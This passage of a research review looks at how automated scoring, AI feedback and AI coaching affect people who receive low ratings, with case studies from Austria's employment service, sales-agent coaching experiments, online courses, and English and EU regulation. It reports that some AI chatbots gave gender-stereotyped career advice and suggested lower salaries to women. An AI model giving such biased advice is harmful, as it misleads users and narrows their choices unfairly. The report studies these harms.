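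Brummelman and colleagues found that children with low self-esteem chose fewer hard pictures after inflated praise, such as "incredibly beautiful", than after ordinary praise, while children with high self-esteem chose more. They suggest that inflated praise sets a standard that insecure children fear they cannot meet again. They also found that adults gave more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem. The models in *Marked Pedagogies* did something similar when they responded enthusiastically to supposedly unmotivated pupils.

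In a second experiment by Brummelman and colleagues from the same year, *On Feeding Those Hungry for Praise*, children played a computer game, were praised for who they were, for what they had done, or not at all, and then won or lost. Those praised for who they were felt more ashamed after losing, especially if they had low self-esteem. So "you're a natural writer" may be a riskier comment than "this paragraph is clear", even if both are friendly.

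These experiments involved one short message and a drawing or a game, and the children believed that the praise came from a person. Enthusiasm from a chatbot may mean less to children because they know a chatbot gives it easily. But a chatbot can praise every draft a child writes.

### Telling helpful adaptation from lowered expectations

Giving every student identical feedback would not solve the problem. A beginner in English may need simpler words, and the trial by Peltzer and colleagues suggested that a weak writer may do better with feedback on one problem at a time. The physics trials also suggested that students at different levels need different help. Tan and colleagues argue that adapting feedback may be better than ignoring students' differences, provided that software makers state openly how and why they do it.

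Simpler feedback and lowered expectations can look alike. Suppose an essay makes a claim without evidence and contains several spelling mistakes. If the pupil is learning English, the software might write, "Your reader needs proof here. Find one fact in the article." The wording is simpler, but the pupil still has to make the same improvement as anyone else. If the software instead praises the pupil's effort and corrects only the spelling, it leaves out the more important criticism.

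A developer could check for this before any student uses the software. Teachers would first agree on the main weaknesses of a few hundred essays. The software would then comment on each essay several times, with only the description of the student changed. Teachers who could not see the descriptions would count how many of those weaknesses each version mentioned. The mark and the main weaknesses should stay the same across versions, though the wording, the order and the number of comments shown at once could vary. Race should not affect the content or the tone, since it is irrelevant to what an essay needs.

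Such tests can also cover teaching material. *HALF* (2025) describes one with 928 topics, each explained at five levels of difficulty. A model chooses explanations for learners who differ in sex and background but have the same learning goal. If it regularly chose easier explanations for women or Arab learners, the learner's group would be affecting its choice.

Even if a system passed this check, researchers would still need an experiment to show that the adaptation helps. They would randomly assign pupils to adapted or standard comments, then have them write another essay without the software. Teachers would mark that essay without knowing which comments the pupil had received. Pupils would predict their marks before seeing them, so that researchers could tell whether the software had given them false confidence.

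The adaptation helped if pupils who received the adapted comments wrote better essays and predicted their marks no less accurately. If they liked the comments more and expected higher marks but wrote worse essays, the software had made them feel better while harming their learning. Researchers would need about 175 pupils in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.3. They would also have to report the results for weak writers separately, because a class average could hide harm to the pupils most likely to receive softened comments.

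## Jobseeker scoring and a career chatbot in Austria

From 2018, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, tested a model that used jobseekers' sex, age, health, care duties and work history to predict whether they would find a job. The data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020, before its nationwide launch. In January 2024 the AMS launched a career chatbot, the Berufsinfomat, and users soon complained that it gave men and women different advice.

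Nobody appears to have measured how either system affected jobseekers' confidence or distress, so evidence on these effects has to come from studies of other career guidance and of automated job suggestions.

### The scoring model

The Viennese research firm Synthesis developed the model. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) lists the personal characteristics the model used: sex, age group, nationality, education, health impairment, care duties, and whether the person had worked in production or services. The model also used data on the local job market and the person's previous four years, including how much they had worked, how often and for how long they had been unemployed, and which AMS programmes they had attended.

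The model estimated each jobseeker's short-term chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and their long-term chance of at least 180 days in the next two years. It classed people with a short-term chance above 66 percent as having "high" prospects and those with a long-term chance below 25 percent as having "low" prospects. Everyone else was in the medium group.

*Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), a training presentation for staff, describes some rules that the AMS added of its own. Anyone with a job offer was rated high, and nobody under 25 could be rated low. The AMS recalculated the ratings every month, using different equations depending on how long someone had been unemployed and how complete their records were. Counting both predictions, there were 96 equations.

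Everyone with the same combination of characteristics received the same score. Only about 7,700 of the 81,000 possible combinations had more than ten past cases. The model did not account for motivation, debt, addiction or housing, according to *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof.

### A mother and a father with the same record

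Holl and colleagues published one of the equations, which gives the short-term chance at the start of unemployment for people with complete records. It could be applied, for example, to a 35-year-old Austrian mother who finished an apprenticeship and works in services. She lives in a district in the middle of the model's five categories. She has worked for at least three-quarters of the past four years, with one short period of unemployment and no AMS courses.

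| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| Care duties | −0.15 |
| District type | −0.18 |
| Unemployed in one of the past four years | +0.65 |
| **Total** | **0.43** |

The logistic formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the total, *x*, into a probability. A total of 0.43 gives 61 percent, which puts the mother in the medium group unless her long-term chance is below 25 percent.

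A father with the same children and the same record would score higher. The model applied a deduction to women and counted care duties only for them, in most cases for 15 years after a birth. The father's total would be 0.72 and his chance 67 percent, which would put him in the high group.

These deductions would have helped the mother in one respect, because the AMS planned to spend most of its training budget on the medium group. Among jobseekers with complete records, the model initially rated 39 percent of men and 21 percent of women high, 58 percent of men and 74 percent of women medium, and 3 percent of men and 5 percent of women low. Similar deductions could have pushed women with weaker records into the low group, but Holl and colleagues did not publish the long-term equation used to assign people to that group.

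Age and health mattered more than sex. Being 50 or older lowered the score by 0.70 points, and a health impairment lowered it by 0.67. If the mother were 51, her chance would be 47 percent. Past unemployment raised the short-term score, perhaps because many seasonal workers lose their jobs every year and soon return to them.

The AMS argued that the model only reflected the "harsh reality" of the job market. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) responds that a single deduction for all women is too crude, since employers in some sectors prefer women. It also criticizes the published equation for simply adding up the deductions for sex, age and origin, because a woman of Turkish descent may face a kind of discrimination that men of Turkish descent and other women do not.

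### What a low rating would have meant

Few people would have received a low rating when they first registered. The share rose steeply with time out of work, and was also high among people with gaps in their records:

| Jobseekers | Rated low | Low ratings that proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records, at the start | 4% | 85% |
| Complete records, after 12 months | 45% | 88% |
| Complete records, after 24 months | 65% | 91% |
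| Migration background, after 6 months | 31% | 83% |
| Interrupted careers in Vienna, at the start | 29% | 89% |

About one in seven of these ratings was a false alarm when made at the start of unemployment, a far smaller share than for the Wisconsin labels. But Allhutter and colleagues note that the AMS published such figures for only a few of its equations, and none for the medium group. The figures also don't show how many people who stayed unemployed had been rated too optimistically.

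A low rating would have changed the help a person received. The AMS wanted to save money on people with high prospects, who would probably find work anyway, and to send those with low prospects to an outside counselling service. According to *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a December 2019 AMS script for advisers, people with low prospects had to attend an information day at the service, but further appointments were voluntary. Those who declined would see their AMS adviser at least once every four months. Unemployment benefit did not depend on the rating, and people with disabilities and those over 50 could still join programmes for them.

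The AMS justified this by saying that expensive programmes did little for people with low prospects. A later evaluation by the Austrian research institute WIFO, *Algorithmic Profiling*, found no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for this group than for people with medium prospects. Moving resources to the medium group therefore did not bring the expected efficiency gains.

This makes the Austrian label potentially more harmful than the one in Wisconsin, where "high risk" was supposed to bring extra help. Allhutter and colleagues mention that Australia, Ireland and Sweden also use profiling to give more support to people at risk of long-term unemployment. They fear that Austria's approach could make its own predictions come true. A person rated low would get less training and stay unemployed, and that result would enter the data for later versions of the model. Advisers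 could have limited this effect by changing ratings.

### How advisers were to explain the rating

Advisers had to discuss the rating with each jobseeker, so jobseekers would have learned their label, unlike most pupils in Wisconsin. Under the script, advisers were to answer questions honestly and respectfully and to focus on the person's opportunities instead of the percentages. If someone asked why their chances were low, the adviser was to say the rating came from a calculation, not a personal opinion, and to name the two most influential criteria.

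Under Kluger and DeNisi's theory, this wording may help by keeping attention away from the jobseeker's character. *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), a leaflet from the responsible ministry, BMASGK, likewise stressed that the rating described a person's chances on the job market and not the person. But jobseekers could do little about the reasons they were given. The script's examples included poor health, childcare and living in a region with few vacancies. A jobseeker cannot remove these obstacles by the next appointment, so giving up would be understandable.

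The explanation was also unreliable. The script presented the two criteria as the ones that had affected the rating most, but Marte-Huainigg told staff in slides that the characteristics shown on screen did not cause the rating. The system gave no such explanation for about 30 percent of jobseekers, mainly young people, recent migrants and people with interrupted careers, because their records were incomplete. Many of the people who most needed an explanation for a low rating would have heard only that their chances were poor.

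Advisers without software can be discouraging too. The AMS told Austria's ombudsman board that advisers' own assessments were more negative than the model's. If so, using the model might have spared some jobseekers an overly negative assessment. Allhutter and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have been cautious because they feared overlooking someone who needed help.

None of this shows how jobseekers would have reacted. Allhutter and colleagues studied documents because the system was still in its test phase and the rules for using it were unclear, so they could not interview advisers and jobseekers about its everyday use. The ministry had promised that a research institute would observe the introduction and report regularly, but the system was never introduced nationwide.

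As in Wisconsin, researchers could have compared people on either side of a cut-off, here a long-term chance of 25 percent, to see whether they differed in depression diagnoses or in how long they kept looking for work. It would still be hard to tell whether the label or the reduced support caused any difference. A trial could separate the two effects by telling only some jobseekers their rating while giving everyone the same help.

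### Five years in court

The data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that no law clearly allowed the AMS to create such scores, and that the system could sometimes make the decision by itself. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban, ruling that the law already allowed the AMS to use the data and that advisers made the final decision.

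The highest administrative court set aside that judgment in December 2023. It relied on a recent European Court of Justice ruling on credit scores, under which a score can itself count as an automated decision if it largely determines how the people using it act. The lower court had to rehear the case because it had not established how much weight advisers would give the rating.

Advisers may rarely overrule a score even when they have the authority to do so. Allhutter and colleagues cite a 2015 study of a similar system in Poland, where advisers hardly ever changed the category the software suggested. Some became suspicious of jobseekers who asked how the software had chosen their category. Austrian advisers might have behaved differently, but they too had little time for each person.

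On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of the AMS, because advisers could overrule the model and use additional information. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting continued use of the system, but the AMS had already deleted its data and development work in autumn 2020, because the ban also covered storage. It lost most of the roughly 2.5 million euros it had invested. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project and that one would now probably use AI instead.

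### The Berufsinfomat and advice to women

The AMS and the AI firm Goodguys built the Berufsinfomat on ChatGPT to answer questions about occupations and training. The OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records complaints that the chatbot recommended science degrees to men and humanities to women. The complaints prompted efforts to correct its answers. Prietl (2024), writing in the journal of a Swiss federal commission, used the chatbot as an example of gender stereotypes in AI.

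The agency viewed the chatbot much more favourably. Thomas Mader, who is responsible for careers information at the AMS, called it a powerful answer to the challenges that AI poses for the field (Mader, in *Mit unserem KI-Tool AMS-Berufsinfomat haben wir im AMS also eine schlagkräftige Antwort*).

The complaints show that the chatbot gave stereotyped advice, but not how often, and the agency's optimism is not evidence that the corrections worked. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, testers would have to ask each question many times, changing only the user's sex, before and after a correction. The older scoring model was easier to criticise because anyone could read the deduction for women in the published equation.

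Other chatbots have similar problems. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) describes an audit of five language models by Ivan Yamshchikov and colleagues. They gave each model profiles of men and women with the same education, experience and job, and asked what salary each person should request. The models consistently advised women to ask for less. GesellschaftsReport BW (2025), a German report on AI and equality, attributes such distortions to training data, mostly male development teams and the way people use the systems.

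Biased advice can harm people without upsetting them. A woman who asks for too little pay may be pleased when the employer agrees, and a school-leaver may never notice that the chatbot left out engineering. Questionnaires about confidence or mood would miss both harms. In other cases the advice might strengthen existing doubts. *Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's advice on science and technology education, cites research in which women studying these subjects at German universities rated themselves lower than men did, although they performed equally well. It is unknown whether a chatbot makes such doubts worse, because auditing its answers does not show how users react to them.

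### Career guidance with and without a counsellor

Research on older forms of career guidance did measure confidence. *Does treatment modality affect career counseling effectiveness?* (Whiston, Brecheisen and Stephens, 2003) pooled studies that directly compared different kinds of guidance. Guidance that involved a counsellor worked better than guidance without one. People who used a computer program and saw a counsellor benefited more than those who used only the program.

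A later meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of career choice interventions* (Whiston, Li and colleagues, 2017), compared people who received guidance with people who did not. The average benefit was about 0.35 standard deviations. Career decision-making self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can choose a suitable career, improved most. Of the elements studied, support from a counsellor made the largest difference.

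These results suggest that an unsupervised career chatbot would be a poor substitute for a counsellor, but the comparison has limits. The programs in the 2003 analysis could not hold a conversation, so a current chatbot might provide some of what they lacked. The later analysis, like the 1996 one on feedback, compared studies that may have differed in other ways. Self-efficacy rose on average, but it could have fallen among people who received discouraging advice. The results also concern guidance that helps people choose a career, which is different from a prediction that they will not find work.

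### Automated suggestions for unemployed people

Software can also help jobseekers without rating them. In *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (2019), Belot, Kircher and Muller invited about 300 unemployed people in Edinburgh to look for work on a website during 12 weekly sessions. For half of them, the site used labour market data to suggest occupations related to the one they wanted, along with current vacancies. These people considered a wider range of jobs and got more interviews. The benefit was greatest for people whose earlier searches had been narrow.

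In *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice during Online Job Search?* (2022), Belot, Kircher and Muller then randomly assigned long-term unemployed people in the United Kingdom to a job search site with or without automatic occupational suggestions. The suggestions had positive effects on the two main outcomes, finding a stable job and earning more than a set amount. The effects were statistically significant among people who used the site at least once, and larger for those who had been unemployed longest.

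A suggestion gives the jobseeker something to try next, as the hints in the physics trials did for weak students, without rating the person's chances. It may be less discouraging than a low rating, but the experiment mainly measured work and earnings, and those results cannot confirm this. Someone who applies for a wider range of jobs may also receive more rejections, so a fair test would have to include people who followed the suggestions and still found no work.

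The British results are also evidence against the reasoning behind the Austrian ratings. After two years without work, about two-thirds of Austrian jobseekers with complete records would have been rated low and steered away from most training. In the British experiment, people who had been unemployed longest gained most from a cheap form of help.

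## AI coaching of sales agents and quitting in an online course

AI coaching software at work usually tells people what they did wrong as well as what to try next, whereas the automated suggestions in the British experiments only gave jobseekers something new to try. In experiments with sales agents, the lowest-ranked agents gained little from an AI coach until researchers reduced the amount of feedback or had a manager deliver it. In a separate study, students on an online course were less likely to finish if they happened to read excellent essays by their classmates.

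These studies used software that predates current language models. Newer experiments often find the largest gains among the weakest workers, but mostly with tools that suggest what to say next rather than assess what someone has already said.

### AI coaches for sales agents

*Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised experiments with software that analysed sales agents' conversations with customers and gave the agents feedback on how to improve. The agents worked for two financial technology companies, according to the researchers' summary, *Coaching Sales Agents?* (2020).

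In one experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned 429 agents to train with either the AI coach or a human one. Middle-ranked agents benefited most from having the AI instead of a person, while the lowest- and highest-ranked agents benefited only slightly. They conclude that the lowest-ranked agents received more information than they could absorb, and that the highest-ranked ones disliked being coached by a machine.

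Every agent in the experiment had a coach, so the results show only that the weakest agents gained little from having an AI coach instead of a human one, not that the AI coach harmed them. This was still disappointing, because they had the most to learn.

To test the overload explanation, the researchers limited the AI's feedback to another 100 low-ranked agents, whose performance improved substantially. A shorter list of mistakes is both easier to learn from and less discouraging, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. Researchers could separate them by telling every agent how many mistakes they had made, then showing some agents the full list and others only the three most important items. If the short list still helped, overload would be the better explanation.

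The last experiment involved 451 agents from the bottom and top of the ranking. Some had the AI coach, some had a human coach, and some had a manager who passed on the AI's feedback. Both low- and high-ranked agents did best when a manager passed on the AI's feedback, and the low-ranked ones improved more.

In the sales-agent study, the same AI supplied the analysis for all the agents, but only some heard it from a person. This is close to a comparison of the same feedback delivered by a person and by an AI, which Liu and Shi's study of essay feedback lacked because the teacher and the AI wrote different comments. But a manager can also leave out minor points or explain a confusing one, so the benefit may have come from better-chosen feedback as well as from human contact.

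### Telling workers that feedback comes from AI

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) separated the effect of the feedback from the effect of knowing that it came from AI. The study followed 265 new employees of a large financial company in Asia, who phoned borrowers to collect overdue payments. The employees were 18 to 22 years old and on probation, so their jobs were insecure.

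Every day for a month, each employee received an email about mistakes in the previous day's calls, with better wording for each one. Either an AI system or an experienced manager had reviewed five of the employee's calls. The email named the AI or a manager as the source, but the company chose the name at random, so about half of the employees received false information. These are the average amounts that each group collected per day, in local currency:

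| Actual source of the feedback | Employees told it was AI | Employees told it was a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees who received the AI's feedback collected about 13 percent more than those who received a manager's. Employees who believed the feedback came from AI collected about 5 percent less than those who believed it came from a manager, a loss equal to roughly 0.4 standard deviations of the employees' results in the previous month. Employees who knew they had an AI coach still collected about 7 percent more than those who knew they had a human one.

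The AI's emails listed about 24 mistakes on average and the managers' about 11. This seems to contradict the overload explanation, since the employees were beginners and did better with the longer list. Perhaps they coped because each mistake came with wording they could use on their next call. Some weak employees may also not have coped, which the average performance would not show. Tong and colleagues compared employees by how long they had worked there, but not by how well they had done before.

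In a survey after the experiment, employees who thought the feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more that AI would replace them. They also seem to have learned less. Among employees who received AI feedback, those who knew its source had stopped making about 14 of their first-week mistakes by the fourth week, compared with 18 for those who thought it came from a manager.

The loss was clear only among employees who had been employed for three months or less. Tong and colleagues suggest this is because longer-serving employees have coworkers to support them and feel safer in their jobs. The evidence for this is weak, because nobody had been employed for more than seven months and the subgroups were small. If the explanation is right, the employees with the least security lose most from knowing that a machine is assessing them.

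An employer could avoid the loss by hiding the source of the feedback, but employees who found out would have good reason to distrust later feedback, including from real managers. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more honest arrangement at a European financial company. Software analysed all of the call-centre agents' calls, and their usual trainers decided what to discuss with them in one-to-one sessions. Some trainers showed agents charts of their progress, which the agents welcomed. Previously, trainers picked three calls per agent, and agents sometimes objected that these were not typical.

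The new sessions shortened calls by about 9 percent on average, with reductions of 17 percent for agents with little experience and 7 percent for those with more. The largest reductions were in the longest calls, where agents had often put customers on hold while they looked for help. The company introduced the software team by team instead of at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would give. The software used fixed categories and was not a language model.

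Concrete advice may also affect confidence differently when it comes from a machine. *Comparing AI coaching and sales manager coaching* (Casenave and Schmitt, 2025) found that concrete, detailed coaching from a manager raised salespeople's self-efficacy. When AI did the coaching, concrete advice worked less well than general advice about goals. This result fits poorly with Kluger and DeNisi's theory, which favours feedback about task details, and is a reason to measure confidence separately from sales.

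### Excellent essays in an online course

Rogers and Feller (2016), in *Discouraged by Peer Excellence*, studied a large free online course in which students graded one another's essays. Software assigned the essays to students but did not score them. Classmates scored each essay from 0 to 9, and the writer received the median, with a small adjustment for students who had judged their own work accurately.

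More than 150,000 people had enrolled, and fewer than 3 percent passed. Rogers and Feller analysed the 5,740 who had written the essay and marked at least three other essays. Because the software assigned essays at random, some students read much better ones than others did. To earn a certificate, students needed a final grade of at least 85.

| Quality of the three essays a student read | Students who earned a certificate |
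|---|---|
| About average | 68% |
| More than one standard deviation above average | 64% |
| The 100 students with the best essays to read | 45% |

The course did not grade on a curve, so a classmate's excellent essay could not lower anyone else's grade. The students who read the best essays apparently became discouraged. Reading poor essays did not make students more likely to finish, perhaps because most already thought they wrote at least as well as their classmates.

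The 45 percent figure comes from only 100 students, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 55 percent. Rogers and Feller had predicted a steady decline as the essays got better, and noticed the sharp drop at the top only when they looked more closely at the data. A safer estimate is the difference of about four percentage points between the fifth of students who read the best essays and everyone else. Some students without a certificate may have finished the course but scored below 85, so the study did not measure quitting alone.

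To find out why students gave up, Rogers and Feller ran an experiment with 361 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants wrote a short essay, then marked either two excellent essays or two poor ones that supposedly came from other participants. Afterwards they could write another essay for a possible bonus. Forty-three percent of those who had marked poor essays did so, compared with 27 percent of those who had marked excellent ones.

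The researchers tested two explanations for why people who had read excellent essays were reluctant to continue. These people were less confident that they could write as well (4.7 against 6.5 on a seven-point scale), and this lower confidence statistically accounted for their reluctance. They also said that writing such essays mattered less to how they saw themselves, but this did not explain who stopped.

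The experiment had no group that read average essays, so the poor essays may have encouraged people as much as the excellent ones discouraged them. The bonus may also explain the result. It went only to the best quarter of essays, so someone who had just read two excellent ones could reasonably decide that a second attempt was not worth the time, without feeling discouraged. This cannot explain the result in the online course, where students did not compete for certificates.

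Neither study found that weak writers were more easily discouraged, but both were too small to detect anything except a large difference. Most students had left the online course before the analysis began, probably including many who were easily discouraged.

Excellent examples can also help students. In the trial by Peltzer and colleagues, weak writers improved most when they received a model essay with a checklist. Those pupils knew the essay was a model, while the online students may have thought the excellent essays were typical of their classmates' work. Rogers and Feller suggest telling students when a piece of work is exceptional, or showing it alongside weaker work, but they tested neither idea.

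### Language models and the weakest workers

Language models have helped weak workers most when they supply words that the worker can use immediately. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Some customer service agents received an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the lowest customer ratings before the experiment improved most. The ratings of the top fifth fell, and their customers came back more often with the same problem, possibly because the assistant interrupted the way these agents worked.

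Ni and colleagues also cite an earlier study of technical support by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which less skilled agents gained most from a similar assistant. These assistants did not give agents negative feedback, so the results are a poor guide to how weak workers respond to it. Agents may also improve by copying good replies, without learning anything.

There is less evidence on language models that comment on a person's work. In a very large experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), researchers received an emailed link to AI comments on a paper they had posted online. Researchers revised about 4.4 percent of these papers soon afterwards, compared with 3.9 percent of the others. The comments had no detectable effect on authors with more resources, so those with fewer probably benefited most. But scientists at poorer institutions are not necessarily weaker scientists,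 and nobody's job depended on the comments.

Two experiments on communication skills also had encouraging results, though they do not show that the weakest participants gained most. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), personal feedback from an AI coach improved all six skills measured and beat a training video on four. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) describes a 75-minute online study in which 94 novice counsellors practised with simulated patients, either with or without AI feedback. The feedback prevented a decline in empathy that occurred with practice alone. It remained difficult to raise the counsellors' self-efficacy while keeping it in line with their performance.

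When people can choose whether to use feedback, the most skilled may gain the most. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) followed 52,000 people on a chess website where a program, not a language model, would analyse any finished game for free. Only 29 percent used it for at least one of their first 50 games. Players who used it seemed to improve, but the average benefit disappeared once the researchers accounted for motivation. Stronger players used the analysis more often and learned more from it, which widened the gap in skill. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), a trial of optional comments in online lessons, likewise found that offering the comments did not by itself raise test scores.

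Skill at using AI also affects who benefits from it. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. The model helped on average, but people who were poor at questioning it and checking its answers gained little or did worse. Neither previous grades nor knowledge of the subject predicted who benefited. A low achiever could therefore do well with an AI coach, but someone who cannot tell good advice from bad would be at risk without help.

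### Effects on persistence

The most direct evidence that feedback makes people quit concerns comparison with others, because Rogers and Feller measured whether students finished an online course. An AI coach might have a similar effect if it shows a struggling sales agent the best call of the week or a table of top sellers. It would be safer to show a call by someone slightly better than the agent, or to compare the agent's latest call with an earlier one.

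The evidence that too much feedback makes people give up is more indirect. In the Groningen trial, more students missed the exam when they received comments as well as a grade. Luo and colleagues measured sales performance, and agents may sell more after shorter feedback even if they never considered leaving. The debt collectors' results are also evidence against a fixed limit on the number of comments. A coach should probably give people only as much feedback as they can try out before the next round.

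Disclosure lowered the debt collectors' performance, but its effect on quitting is unknown. None of them left during the month, whatever they believed about the source. Lower trust and greater fear of replacement could still lead people to quit over a longer time, particularly new employees who have no manager to reassure them.

Few studies of AI at work examine how low-rated employees feel. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a voice program that managers use to practise difficult conversations, often about employees with low ratings. Among employees whose rating had fallen, job satisfaction differed by 4.3 percentage points depending on whether the manager had practised with the program. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more, so this result is inconclusive. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* is a registered randomised trial of AI tools for sales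 and support staff at a large technology firm. Its main outcomes include satisfaction, staff departures and differences by skill, so it could show whether weak performers leave sooner or later when they have such tools.

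## Safeguards for use without a teacher or counsellor

Low-ranked sales agents did best when a manager passed on the AI coach's feedback. A pupil who asks a chatbot to mark an essay at home has no one to do this, so protection has to come from the product's design and the rules its maker follows. Under England's standards for AI products in schools, suppliers should look for signs of distress and alert a member of staff. EU law bans some ways of detecting distress. Its main duties for software that marks pupils or rates workers will not apply until December 2027. Neither set of rules specifically requires a test of how low scores affect the people who receive them. Such a test is feasible for common harms such as quitting a course, but testing for rarer ones such as diagnosed depression would need thousands of people in each group.

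### England's standards for AI products in schools

The Department for Education last updated its product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2025), on 19 January 2026, adding sections on mental health, manipulation, and emotional and cognitive development. Chantler-Hicks reports in *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress* that the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, pointed to cases that had raised fears of a link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm.

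Products for learners should now watch for signs of distress, including:

- negative emotions in a learner's language or behaviour
- mentions of suicide, self-harm, or conditions such as depression and anxiety
- phrases such as "no one will help"
- a sudden increase in requests for help or in use at night
- repeated refusal to end a session

The product should respond in tiers, for example by pointing the learner to suitable support pages or alerting the school's safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection. Its replies should always direct the learner to human help and never encourage secrecy. Suppliers should confirm the safeguarding lead's contact details before activating the product. They should also publish a protocol for mental health crises.

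The list of signs does not include a run of low marks, so a pupil who fails five practice essays in a week and writes nothing about it might not trigger an alert. The mental health section lists tutoring programs, chatbots and writing aids among the products it covers, but not marking software. That list is not exhaustive, so a marking program that pupils use themselves should probably meet the same standards.

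The standards' section on emotional development discourages products from imitating a person. Products should avoid phrases such as "I think", which also rules out writing "I know you can do this" under a weak essay. They should not invite pupils to talk about their feelings, so a product that follows the standards can detect only the distress that pupils reveal unprompted.

The rules on manipulation apply to marking software because they cover all products for learners and teachers. They ban flattery, unjustified confidence, pressure to keep up with classmates, and the use of guilt or fear as motivation. A program would break them by calling a failing essay brilliant, and arguably also by presenting a doubtful mark as certain.

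The standards are guidance, and Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools in schools did not yet meet the new sections. On 10 November 2026 the department set out plans to run its own certification scheme. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the department may make participation a legal requirement if too few suppliers join. Suppliers would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

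The value of a certificate will depend on what the department checks. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten educational technology platforms, told the UK parliament that current checks rely on documents and do not test whether products are safe in real use. The safeguards are also designed for products that a school has bought. When a teenager uses a free chatbot at home, or an adult uses one to look for work, there is no safeguarding lead to alert.

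### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. In education, the high-risk uses include deciding on admissions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education they should receive, and detecting cheating in exams. In employment, they include selecting job applicants, monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, and deciding on promotions or dismissals. Essay-marking software and an AI coach whose scores reach a manager would therefore usually count as high-risk, but a chatbot that only suggests careers probably would not.

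The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them by 16 months (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on exploiting vulnerability and on inferring emotions at school or work | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, but see below |
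| High-risk duties in education and employment, including human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

The right to an explanation appears to keep its original start date. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the right is in the ninth. But the right applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. Someone who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may therefore be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

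Once the right takes full effect, an organisation using the software will have to explain the AI's part in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the main elements of that decision. This would help a student whom a college rejected because of an automated score, but the right will not cover a practice mark, however discouraging.

The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are trusting the output too readily, and override it. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not require a person to check every result, so a school could meet these duties with one trained teacher who oversees thousands of automated marks and reads few of them.

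The duties also do not apply when people use AI privately. A student who asks a general chatbot to mark an essay is not an organisation with oversight duties, and the chatbot's maker may not have them either if it never intended the product for marking.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers only vulnerability due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, not past failure or low confidence. It also applies only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover an app that tried to sell expensive tutoring to poor teenagers by frightening them with predictions of failure. It almost certainly would not cover an honest but discouraging score.

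The ban on inferring emotions can conflict with the English approach. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing, but not from the meaning of written words. Software in an EU school may therefore react when a pupil writes "no one will help", but an AI coach that infers stress from a sales agent's tone of voice would normally be illegal. The ban has an exception for medical or safety reasons, but under the guidelines it is too narrow to cover systems for detecting burnout or depression at work or school.

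### Comments, next steps and rankings

The rules leave the presentation of low scores largely to developers, so the evidence for different designs matters. Comments on the task have reasonably good support, including the trial in which weak writers improved most with a checklist and a model essay. But the missed exams in Groningen suggest that more comments are not always better. A cautious design would show the most important problem first and hold back the others until the user has tried to fix it.

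Every low score should also come with advice on what to do next, since advice made negative feedback much less discouraging in the laboratory experiments that Fong and colleagues pooled. The advice has to be about something the person can change, unlike the poor health or home region that Austrian advisers would have given as reasons for some low ratings.

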